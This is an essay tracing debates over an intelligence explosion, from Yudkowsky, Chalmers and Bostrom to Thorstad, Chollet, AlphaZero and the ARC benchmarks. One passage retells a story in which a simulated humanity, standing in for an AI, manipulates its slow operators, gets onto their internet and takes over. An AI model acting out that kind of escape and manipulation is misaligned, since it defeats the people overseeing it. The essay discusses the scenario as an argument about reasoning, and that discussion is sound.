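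Yudkowsky suggested that a machine with this sense might surpass human programmers even if its general intelligence were fairly primitive. This has some support, because people do poorly at tasks for which they lack a suitable sense. Even someone who understands how vision works could not reason fast enough to interpret a moving scene from a list of light intensities.

A perfect codic cortex is impossible, since mathematicians have proved that no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they give the same results. Human vision isn't perfectly general either. It copes only with the kinds of image found in nature and would be useless on random dots. Yudkowsky even thought that a codic cortex that worked equally well on every possible program would be a sign of bad design.

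He did not expect anyone to build a codic cortex early. Changing one character in a program often breaks it, while changing one dot in a picture hardly matters, so a sense for code is harder to design than a sense for images. He also warned that the familiar strengths of computers, such as tireless repetition and exact memory, would not necessarily carry over to a real AI, which he thought was no more a computer program than a person is a cell. Developers have since built models that program very well by training them on large amounts of code, without designing a codic cortex for them.

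### Learning physics from a few pictures

A mind might also draw more conclusions from the same evidence. Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, argues this with a story set in a world where the average person has an IQ of 140 on our scale. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, and each flicker carries one bit of information. They stop after about six weeks, and the complete message is half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photograph.

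The scientists of this world notice that the message nearly repeats itself every 16,384 bits, which suggests a picture made of rows. Over several years they arrive at two main theories, one that the picture shows objects in five-dimensional space and the other that it encodes a simple computing system. To guard against theories that merely fit the data after the fact, they show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

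Ten years later a second picture arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. The third forces a major change to the scientists' physics. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expected, and by then they have largely worked out the physics of another universe.

Humanity plays the role of the AI in this story. The senders are slow and not very bright, and they are running our universe as a simulation. People learn the senders' psychology, talk their way onto the senders' internet and take over. This takes three days in the senders' time, which is half a billion years for the people in the simulation.

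Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

The story illustrates that a great deal of thinking can partly make up for a shortage of data. But it doesn't isolate better reasoning as neatly as Vinge's dog example isolates speed, because humanity also has the advantages of speed and numbers, with ten years to study each picture and a planet full of brilliant scientists. The story also doesn't show how much thinking a cleverer mind could save.

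### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Yudkowsky's standard for perfect use of evidence was Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s, long before his growth model. It predicts a sequence of ones and zeros in four steps:

1. Treat every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the sequence.
2. Give a program that is L bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so that each extra bit halves the weight. (The programs use a code in which none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.)
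3. When a new bit arrives, discard every program that predicted something else.
4. To predict the next bit, compare the total weight of the surviving programs that predict a one with that of those that predict a zero.

Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101. One 20-bit program prints "01" forever. Another prints "01" four times and then only ones, and it needs 30 bits because it has to specify when to change. Both fit the evidence, but the shorter program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight. The method therefore treats a zero as much more likely than a one to come next.

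If some program is producing the sequence, the method makes only a limited number of mistakes. Each time it predicts wrongly, at least half of the remaining weight was on the wrong answer, and the method discards that weight. The total starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the weight of the true program, which is never discarded. If the true program is 500 bits long, its weight is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, so the method can be wrong at most 500 times, however long the sequence continues.

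AIXI, which ranked highest on Legg and Hutter's scale, adds actions to this. Its hypotheses are programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. For each course of action, AIXI calculates the reward each surviving program predicts, averages these predictions using the weights, and chooses the action with the highest average.

The advantage of perfect reasoning also has a limit. *That Alien Message* acknowledges that one bit of evidence cannot, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To find the right one of a billion equally likely hypotheses, a perfect reasoner needs about 30 yes-or-no observations. A reasoner who eliminates only a quarter of the remaining hypotheses each time needs about 72, and one who eliminates 1% needs about 2,060. So the gain depends on how much evidence people waste, which Yudkowsky did not measure. Researchers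 have since begun to compare how efficiently people and machines learn.

A more serious objection is that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Some programs run forever without producing another bit, and no general method can identify all of them, so nobody can calculate the weights exactly. Setting a time limit for each program removes that problem but leaves far too many programs to try. There are about 10¹⁵⁰ possible strings of 500 bits, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

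So there is room to reason better than humans do, but this alone doesn't show whether any machine could do much better. Einstein found general relativity without trying 10¹⁵⁰ alternatives because he had good ideas about where to look, and a machine might have better ones. Yudkowsky was willing to bet, though not at very extreme odds, that even a superintelligence wouldn't come close to using its evidence perfectly.

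### What a falling apple can reveal

Even unlimited computing power cannot extract information that the evidence doesn't contain. A computational physicist used this point to dispute the webcam claim in the 2023 post *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* In Newton's theory, masses attract one another, but two falling apples do not visibly move together because the attraction between them is billions of times weaker than the force of a gentle breeze. To measure gravity between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

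The video also fits simpler explanations, such as that the ground pulls on everything equally or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's theory requires an unseen object, the Earth, about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. The evidence for preferring Einstein's theory to Newton's came from tiny effects on Mercury's orbit and on starlight passing near the Sun, which are not visible in a video of an apple.

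Several commenters replied that general relativity might be the simpler theory for a mind familiar with the mathematics, even though it is harder to compute with. The physicist granted that it may have been simpler for someone who knew what Einstein knew, but not for a machine that had seen three pictures. Another commenter pointed out that a complete hypothesis has to specify not only the laws of physics but also that there is a camera, a planet and an apple, and where they are. These details probably take far more bits than the laws.

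The physicist has the stronger argument, at least about what the machine could conclude. Before the first frame, a Solomonoff reasoner's list already includes general relativity and every other theory that a computer can simulate, so the weight it gives general relativity matters more than the fact that it considers it. With so little evidence, that weight depends mostly on the starting weights, which depend on the programming language used to measure each program's length.

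A real AI would not be limited to three frames, as the post acknowledges. It could read about Cavendish's experiment and the orbit of Mercury, and ask people to run new experiments. The shortage of evidence would then matter mainly for questions where nobody has yet made the right measurement.

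## 2010 to 2014: The argument in premises and the lists of digital advantages

The thought experiments of the 1990s and 2000s left it unclear what a sceptic would have to deny. The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, tried to fix this in *The Singularity* (2010). He split the argument into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where the argument went wrong. Over the next four years, other writers listed the advantages that a digital mind would have. A decade later, the philosopher David Thorstad made one of the most detailed attacks on the argument.

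### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, which is roughly what AGI means here. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

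He sets generous time limits, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon" meaning within decades. Each premise also assumes that there are no "defeaters", meaning anything, such as a war or a ban, that keeps people or machines from using an ability they have.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the simulation would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Some philosophers reply that a simulated brain would not really understand anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

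He thought AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years. He thought that the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

### A method that people can extend

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction makes human-level minds, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't give parents more intelligent children. Brain emulation on its own isn't extendible either, because past a certain point, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers argued that AI would come either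 from an extendible method or from one, such as emulation, that would help people find an extendible method.

Machine learning did become the leading method, and developers have extended it many times. But getting from AI to AI+ means going from matching an average person to surpassing the cleverest person alive, and a method that is easy to improve may not be easy to improve by that much.

An opponent could deny the step altogether by claiming that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that they can build minds no smarter than themselves. Chalmers thought it would be a strange coincidence if the limit fell exactly at the human level. The abstraction barrier is the worry that machines trained on human writing cannot form concepts that no human has had. It is a stronger objection because it explains why the limit might be near the human level.

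### Proportional gains

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument applied one generation at a time. Chalmers recognized that this step requires a "proportionality thesis", his term for the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer. After 49 generations, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first one. Chalmers suggests a multiple of this size as a possible threshold for AI++. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than those people.

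The thesis needs to hold only for one kind of system that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach AI++. The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. On a logarithmic scale, repeated gains of 10% are equal steps, so the explosion looks like steady progress. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to scales that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

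His evidence for the thesis is thin. He notes that fairly small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design, and he compares Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important.

Some researchers deny that intelligence is a single, measurable thing, so Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires an ability that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it can build systems with more still. It also requires another ability that people care about and that rises with the first. For example, programming might amplify itself, and scientific reasoning might rise with it. The process could start in a machine whose overall intelligence was well below the human level.

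This fits today's jagged AI systems better than the original does, but it leaves open how far other abilities would follow. Chalmers found it more plausible that they would follow for science than for happiness, though he added that a machine might get better at designing happy systems without being happy itself.

### What could prevent it

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three groups:

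- **Structural obstacles:** No ability amplifies itself for long. People may be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or each round of improvement may bring less than the last.
- **Correlation obstacles:** Programming or some other ability explodes, but the abilities that people care about do not rise with it.
- **Manifestation obstacles:** People or machines could continue but don't. A disaster or a shortage of energy might stop them, governments might ban the research, or a machine might decide that creating a successor is not in its interests.

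He thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He considered a lack of will more likely than any such obstacle to stop the process, but he was not confident that it would. When he discussed the subject at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the government would not try to prevent AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

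A lack of will differs from the other objections because it could prevent superintelligence even if all of Chalmers's premises were true. For example, every country could ban the research and enforce the ban.

### Faster is not the same as more intelligent

Chalmers assumes that speeding up a mind does not alone make it more intelligent. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, explored the consequences by imagining a virtual world, something like an online game, inhabited by digital minds. If its operators used extra computing power to run everything in it faster, including the minds, nobody inside would feel any difference in their own lives. If they had a window onto the real world, they would see it slow down.

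People outside would see the inhabitants speed up until they became impossible to follow. Eventually the activity might look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. Hutter concluded that an intelligence explosion might occur without anyone inside or outside being able to observe it.

If a mind speeds up but its surroundings don't, it can think longer about each thing it observes but observes less per hour of thinking, so its decisions become better reasoned but less well informed. If only the surroundings speed up, the opposite happens, as when slow colleagues begin to answer promptly. Adding more inhabitants doesn't make any individual more intelligent, though it might make the society as a whole more intelligent. Hutter saw no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part, although ant colonies seem cleverer than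 ants.

A fast mind can still outperform people. If it does a year's work in a day, it will win almost any contest with a deadline, even if its thoughts seem ordinary to it. But if speed is its only advantage, it will also make the same mistakes in that day that a person would make in a year.

Hutter also considered whether intelligence has a ceiling. On the scale he designed with Legg it does, because no agent can score higher than AIXI. If a score approaches a ceiling of 1, plotting 1/(1 − score) instead gives a curve that goes to infinity, but he didn't think this would be a real intelligence explosion. The important question is how far humans are below the ceiling. Hutter noted that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster. He knew of no good argument that humans are near the ceiling and doubted that they are, but he couldn't rule it out.

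### Four lists of advantages

Chalmers says little in his argument about what would make a digital mind better than a person. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) groups the possible advantages under four headings: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and the handicaps of human minds. Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) lists seven advantages. Bostrom's 2014 book lists ten, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Genewein and colleagues listed six in 2026.

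The table combines the four lists. "Yes" means the advantage is its own item in a list, and "partly" means it comes up under another item.

| Advantage | How it works | Sotala | Muehlhauser and Salamon | Bostrom | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Electronic parts and signals are faster than neurons, so a chain of steps takes less time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parallel size | A computer can fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit in a skull | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
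| Copying | A copy starts with everything the original knows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memory | The mind can store more and consider more at once | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shared learning | When one copy learns something, the others can load it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Editing | Someone can change part of the mind, test the result and undo it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goal coordination | Copies with the same goal don't need to bargain with or police each other | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
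| Freedom from human biases | The mind need not have the mental shortcuts that evolution gave people | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New built-in skills | The mind can have dedicated machinery for programming, as people have for vision | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No fatigue | The mind doesn't tire or get bored | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fast input and output | The mind can read, sense and write far more per second | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
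| Moving between computers | The mind can switch to better hardware, perhaps even while running | Partly | No | No | Yes |

Speed, size and copying appear in all four lists. Only the advantages in the last two rows were first listed separately in 2026. Genewein and colleagues include only advantages that grow as computers become more powerful, so their omission of several older ones doesn't necessarily mean they doubt them.

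Bostrom put the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 signals per second and that of a microprocessor at about two billion, ten million times as many. Like Good's comparison, this applies to single components and not to whole minds. But slow neurons do limit what people can do quickly. Bostrom estimated that anything a brain does in under a second involves at most about a hundred steps in sequence.

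Slow signals also limit the size of a brain. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres per second. If any two parts of a brain must be able to exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second, the brain can't be much larger than a tenth of a cubic metre. Under the same condition, an electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet.

Even a small gain in speed adds up. Sotala notes that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month of extra thinking each year. But buying more hardware does not always buy speed. If *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of a task, they finish it faster by a factor of

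1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

By Amdahl's law, if processors can share 90% of a task, a thousand of them finish it 9.9 times as fast as one, and no number of them can finish it more than ten times as fast. Sotala therefore thought extra processors might mostly help a mind pursue more trains of thought and take more into account in each decision.

Sotala also warned that, apart from hardware and copying, nearly all the advantages depend on how easily someone can understand and modify the mind. He thought designers could build an AGI to be easy to understand, and that it might even read its own design documents. But no document explains what each weight in a language model does. Sotala described a cruder method that would still work, which is to make thousands of copies, alter each one differently, test them all and keep the best.

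It has also become less certain that an AGI would be free of human biases. People often answer an easy question in place of a hard one. For instance, when asked how much a company will grow in the next five years, they may just think about how fast it has grown so far. Sotala suggested that an AGI might never have such biases. That was reasonable to expect of a mind designed from scratch, but a language model learns from human writing and can pick up human habits of thought from it.

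Shared learning, however, now looks easier. Bostrom pointed out that two minds can exchange memories directly only if they store them in the same format, and he did not expect the first brain emulations to do so. Copies of one language model automatically use the same format.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system in many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, so it can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice.

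This is broader than his 1998 definition, under which a fast human-level mind was only a "weak superintelligence". It is also broader than Chalmers's. An average human mind running a million times faster could be a speed superintelligence, but for Chalmers it would not even be AI+.

A collective needs tasks that its members can divide among themselves. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that it also generally has more communication overhead than a single fast mind.

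Bostrom argued that any of the three forms could eventually produce the other two, because it could develop the necessary technology. A collective might also become a single mind if its members grew closely enough integrated. So which form came first might not matter much in the long run.

This assumes that the minds can do AI research. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article from the think tank IEET, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel observed that not all people can. An AGI that met only the minimum standard might be a good household servant but no use in an AI laboratory. They concluded that such a machine would not start an intelligence explosion, because progress would still depend on how deeply and quickly people could think. A million copies of it would presumably not start one either.

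The physicist David Deutsch objected to the idea that AI would be a special technology, since "we already have billions of humans". *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* replies that speed, copying and shared goals would be transformative by themselves. Sotala gives a fuller answer to a similar objection, that companies and governments are already more powerful intelligences than any individual. An organisation can hire more people, but it can't make them think faster or copy a skill from one person to another. As it grows, its members also have more opportunity to leave the work to others or pursue their own interests. Copies of an AI that all wanted the same thing would avoid much of this.

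### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may come close to the human level. He disputes the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. In an earlier working paper, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions behind this claim "implausible". In the published version he calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend.

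Many things grow rapidly for a while and then slow down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad therefore thinks anyone who predicts sustained acceleration needs very good evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect a slowdown.

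Good ideas get harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad thinks machine researchers would face the same trend, because the problems cause it, not the people working on them.

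A single slow step can also hold up progress. New hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physics also limits how small transistors can get, and those in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Finally, more computing power seems to bring less than proportional gains in ability. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

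He then argues that Chalmers and Bostrom don't overcome these doubts. Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers.

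Bostrom's argument is more mathematical. If *I* is the machine's intelligence, *E* is the effort that goes into improving it, and *R* is the difficulty of each further improvement, then:

d*I*/d*t* = *E*/*R*

Bostrom supposes that constant human effort doubles a system's capacity every eighteen months, roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. The system then grows at a rate proportional to its intelligence, *I*, while the effort, *E*, stays the same, so the difficulty of improving it, *R*, must be falling in proportion to 1/*I*. Once the machine does most of the work of improving itself, *E* also rises in proportion to *I*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *I*². Intelligence then becomes infinite in finite time, as in Solomonoff's model. In Bostrom's example, it doubles within 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

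Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, because chip makers kept up their pace only by spending far more on research, and that intelligence was not what doubled. If improvements have been getting harder, the same equation gives much slower growth.

I think this refutes Bostrom's use of the historical trend.

The record of chip research can also support the case for fast growth, so it does not show that growth would be slow. Chips kept improving exponentially even as the research got eighteen times harder, because companies kept adding researchers and money. If AI systems can do the research, copying them is another way to add researchers.

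### Replies, and the premises that survive

Chalmers had anticipated part of the objection, arguing that even if returns diminish, a limited increase in intelligence and a large increase in speed would together have some of the same effects as an explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, go further and argue from empirical evidence that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. The outcome depends on how quickly returns fall, which researchers have since tried to estimate.

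The linear gains in chess are also larger than they sound, because every 400 points on the chess rating scale multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds, and it was enough to take chess programs past every human player.

The physical limits on computing speed are far above estimates of the brain's speed. Sotala cites an estimate that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could perform at most about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, while Hutter puts the brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶. Nobody knows how to build a computer close to the physical limit, but that limit gives no reason to expect machines to stop near the human level.

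Genewein and colleagues accept Thorstad's main point. They call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and note that growth in natural systems usually slows long before it reaches a singularity. They still think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, which is compatible with accepting his point. Suppose, in Bostrom's equation, that the machine does all the work of improving itself, so that *E* is proportional to *I*. If each improvement is as hard as the last, growth is exponential. If the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear and there is no explosion, but the machine still eventually passes every level of intelligence, including ours. It would stop at some level only if the difficulty became infinite there, although a steep enough rise in difficulty could mean that it takes a very long time to pass that level.

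Thorstad's objections therefore damage Chalmers's third premise much more than the first two. Thorstad grants something close to the first, that there will be AI. His objections hardly affect the second, that AI would lead to AI+, because surpassing the most intelligent person may take only a few rounds of improvement. He says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and he allows that machines may have better memories and learn faster than people. The third premise is more vulnerable because it requires machines to keep improving until they are as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, and to get there within decades.

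Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, outperforming tens of thousands of experts, probably lies between AI+ and AI++. Diminishing returns may not matter much if a few better designs and many copies are enough to reach that standard, but they could delay superintelligence for a long time if it takes dozens of successive redesigns.

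## 2016 to 2019: Game programs that passed the best humans, and the sceptics' case

Board games were the first fields in which machines went from beginner to better than any person, so they are an early test of whether progress stalls at the human level. Progress did not stall there in chess, Go or draughts. But games have features that most work lacks, and between 2017 and 2019 several sceptics gave reasons to expect general intelligence to develop differently.

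### Learning Go without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. There are usually far too many possible moves for a computer to look far ahead by trying them all. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned from games between human experts, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules. It improved by repeating four steps:

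1. A neural network looks at a position, rates each possible move and estimates who will win.
2. The program looks ahead, spending most of its effort on the moves that the network rates highly, and then chooses one. Because it has looked ahead, its choice is usually better than the network's first guess.
3. It plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules decide who has won.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's ratings come closer to the moves the search chose, and its estimates come closer to the actual result.

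The network can then immediately predict moves that previously took a search to find. The next search starts from these better predictions, so it finds even better moves.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million games.

DeepMind then applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes the resulting program, AlphaZero. It overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training, and the shogi champion Elmo after less than two. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 specialised chips generated the practice games. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat Stockfish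 28 times and drew the rest, and it beat Elmo by 90 to 8 with two draws. It also beat AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero won because it was better at judging which moves were worth considering, though it used far more computing on each position. This advantage is closer to what Bostrom calls quality than to what he calls speed.

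*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong. The method was general, but DeepMind used it to train a separate network for each game, and the one that mastered chess had learned nothing about Go.

### Decades within the human range

AI Impacts estimated how long programs took to pass through the range of human ability, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*.

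| Game | First attempt to human beginner | Beginner to superhuman | Superhuman to the best level by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | About 49 years | About 11 years |
| Go | 0 to 19 years | More than 30 years | 3 years |
| English draughts | About 4 years | About 38 years | 13 years |

None of these programs stopped at the level of the human champion. The limit that draughts programs reached was perfect play, which researchers proved in 2007 leads to a draw when both sides achieve it.

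The linear gains in chess that Thorstad cites against an intelligence explosion are also evidence against a plateau at the human level. In a graph published by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the best programs' ratings rise in an almost straight line from the 1980s onwards, with no change in slope as they pass the ratings of the best human players.

The long time programs took to cross the range of human ability counts against the idea that people are so similar in ability that a machine would go from below the least able to beyond the most able almost at once. Yudkowsky has described humans as "one tiny little dot" in the space of possible minds. In chess, the human range is fairly wide. Ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2,882, which gives the record holder expected odds of about 160,000 to one against the beginner.

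Programs crossed the range of human ability faster at other tasks. AI Impacts found that they took about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, and only three to get from untrained to trained human level at classifying images. These times also depend on how much effort and money people put in.

### Exact rules, free practice and a clear score

*AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) argues that Go belongs to the easiest category of AI problems, and that only its enormous number of possible moves makes it hard. The rules specify exactly what each move does, so a program can simulate the game perfectly. The whole board is visible. Practice games take few resources, and losing one does no harm. The winner is always clear at the end.

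Running a school has none of these features. Nobody can simulate a new curriculum accurately, a real trial takes years and affects real children, and people disagree about what would count as success. A machine therefore could not learn the job through millions of trials.

AlphaGo Zero is also relevant to the abstraction barrier. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported that it created new moves and surpassed a program that had studied human games, although it had learned only the rules from people. Machines may be able to get past human concepts in the same way wherever they can easily check their own work, as they often can in mathematics and programming. In other fields they need human data or slow experiments.

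### Chollet's case that intelligence depends on its surroundings

In November 2017, a month after AlphaGo Zero appeared, the AI researcher François Chollet published the essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which his institute, MIRI, published.

Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average over all possible problems. He argued that every intelligence we know of is specialised. An octopus is good at living as an octopus, but a human brain in its body might not survive more than a few days.

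Yudkowsky replied that "all possible problems" includes worlds with no regularities, where a thousand heads in a row are no evidence about the next toss. Our world has regularities, and some methods can learn more of them than others.

Take three ways of predicting a coin. The crudest always gives heads a 73% chance, which works for only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule learns from the tosses so far. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

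(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at about two thirds. The rule works for a coin with any bias, but if the tosses keep repeating HTT, its estimate settles at one third and misses the pattern. A person would see the pattern and predict almost every toss correctly. The person is more general than Laplace's rule, which is more general than the fixed guess, though none of them is best on every conceivable sequence. A machine could be more general than a person in the same sense.

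Chollet's better argument was that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human intelligence, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago had few ways to use the gift. People with exceptional IQs do not have exceptional power over the world. He concluded that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do, so a better brain alone would not achieve much.

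Yudkowsky answered that differences between people tell us little about what other kinds of mind could do. People have built rockets, which even the cleverest chimpanzee never did. No person could have worked out Go strategy alone and then beaten the masters, but AlphaGo Zero did so in three days.

The Go example is weaker than it looks, because Go is one of the few subjects that a mind can learn without any contact with the world. Language models are a better answer to Chollet. They depend on human culture, as he said an intelligence must, but they can absorb far more of it than any person can read. This dependence would limit a machine mainly where people have not yet discovered the knowledge it needs, or have not written it down.

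Chollet also argued that no single AI could design a better one, since no single person can. Civilisation as a whole designs AI systems. This is the gap in Good's argument again. Yudkowsky pointed out that groups often combine their abilities badly, as when the world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online. But chess needs only one strong player, while designing and building a new AI system also takes chips, data and long experiments.

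Finally, Chollet claimed that self-improving systems tend to progress linearly because bottlenecks appear. In an earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, he proposed a model in which science advances linearly even though the number of scientists grows exponentially. Under this model, a self-improving AI with fixed computing resources would soon stagnate. If its resources grew exponentially, it could make linear progress, or faster-than-linear progress if they grew quickly enough.

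Yudkowsky agreed that science had advanced roughly linearly in recent decades, but he blamed bureaucracy. That explanation is not very convincing, since science would also have advanced this way if researchers had made the easier discoveries first. His stronger argument was that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its many bottlenecks, because people find ways round them.

Chollet's arguments, like Thorstad's objections, are compatible with machines eventually passing people, because linear progress would still take them that far. Chollet accepted that civilisation might one day build artificial brains more intelligent than a person's, and his arguments are about how fast machines would improve after that.

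### Chollet's own test

Chollet thinks the best measure of intelligence is how efficiently someone learns a new skill. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles, called ARC, to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Because every puzzle uses a different rule, memorised answers help little.

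A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. In the 2026 contest, four teams passed 85% and the best scored 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover what each action does and what the goal is. AlphaGo Zero was given the rules of Go and could practise without limit, but in ARC-AGI-3 every action counts, because the score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed when they first saw the game.

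*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best language models scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch and 7.78% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. A score of 100% means only that a system is at least as efficient as the human baseline on every level, so the test cannot measure how far a machine exceeds human efficiency.

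The 99.9% score also depended on the software around the model, which preserved the model's reasoning from one move to the next. With the standard software, which lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write, the same model scored 62.7%. This gives some support to Chollet's view that intelligence belongs to a whole system, not just a brain. But this system took very little time to improve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a large gain for an earlier model without any new training.

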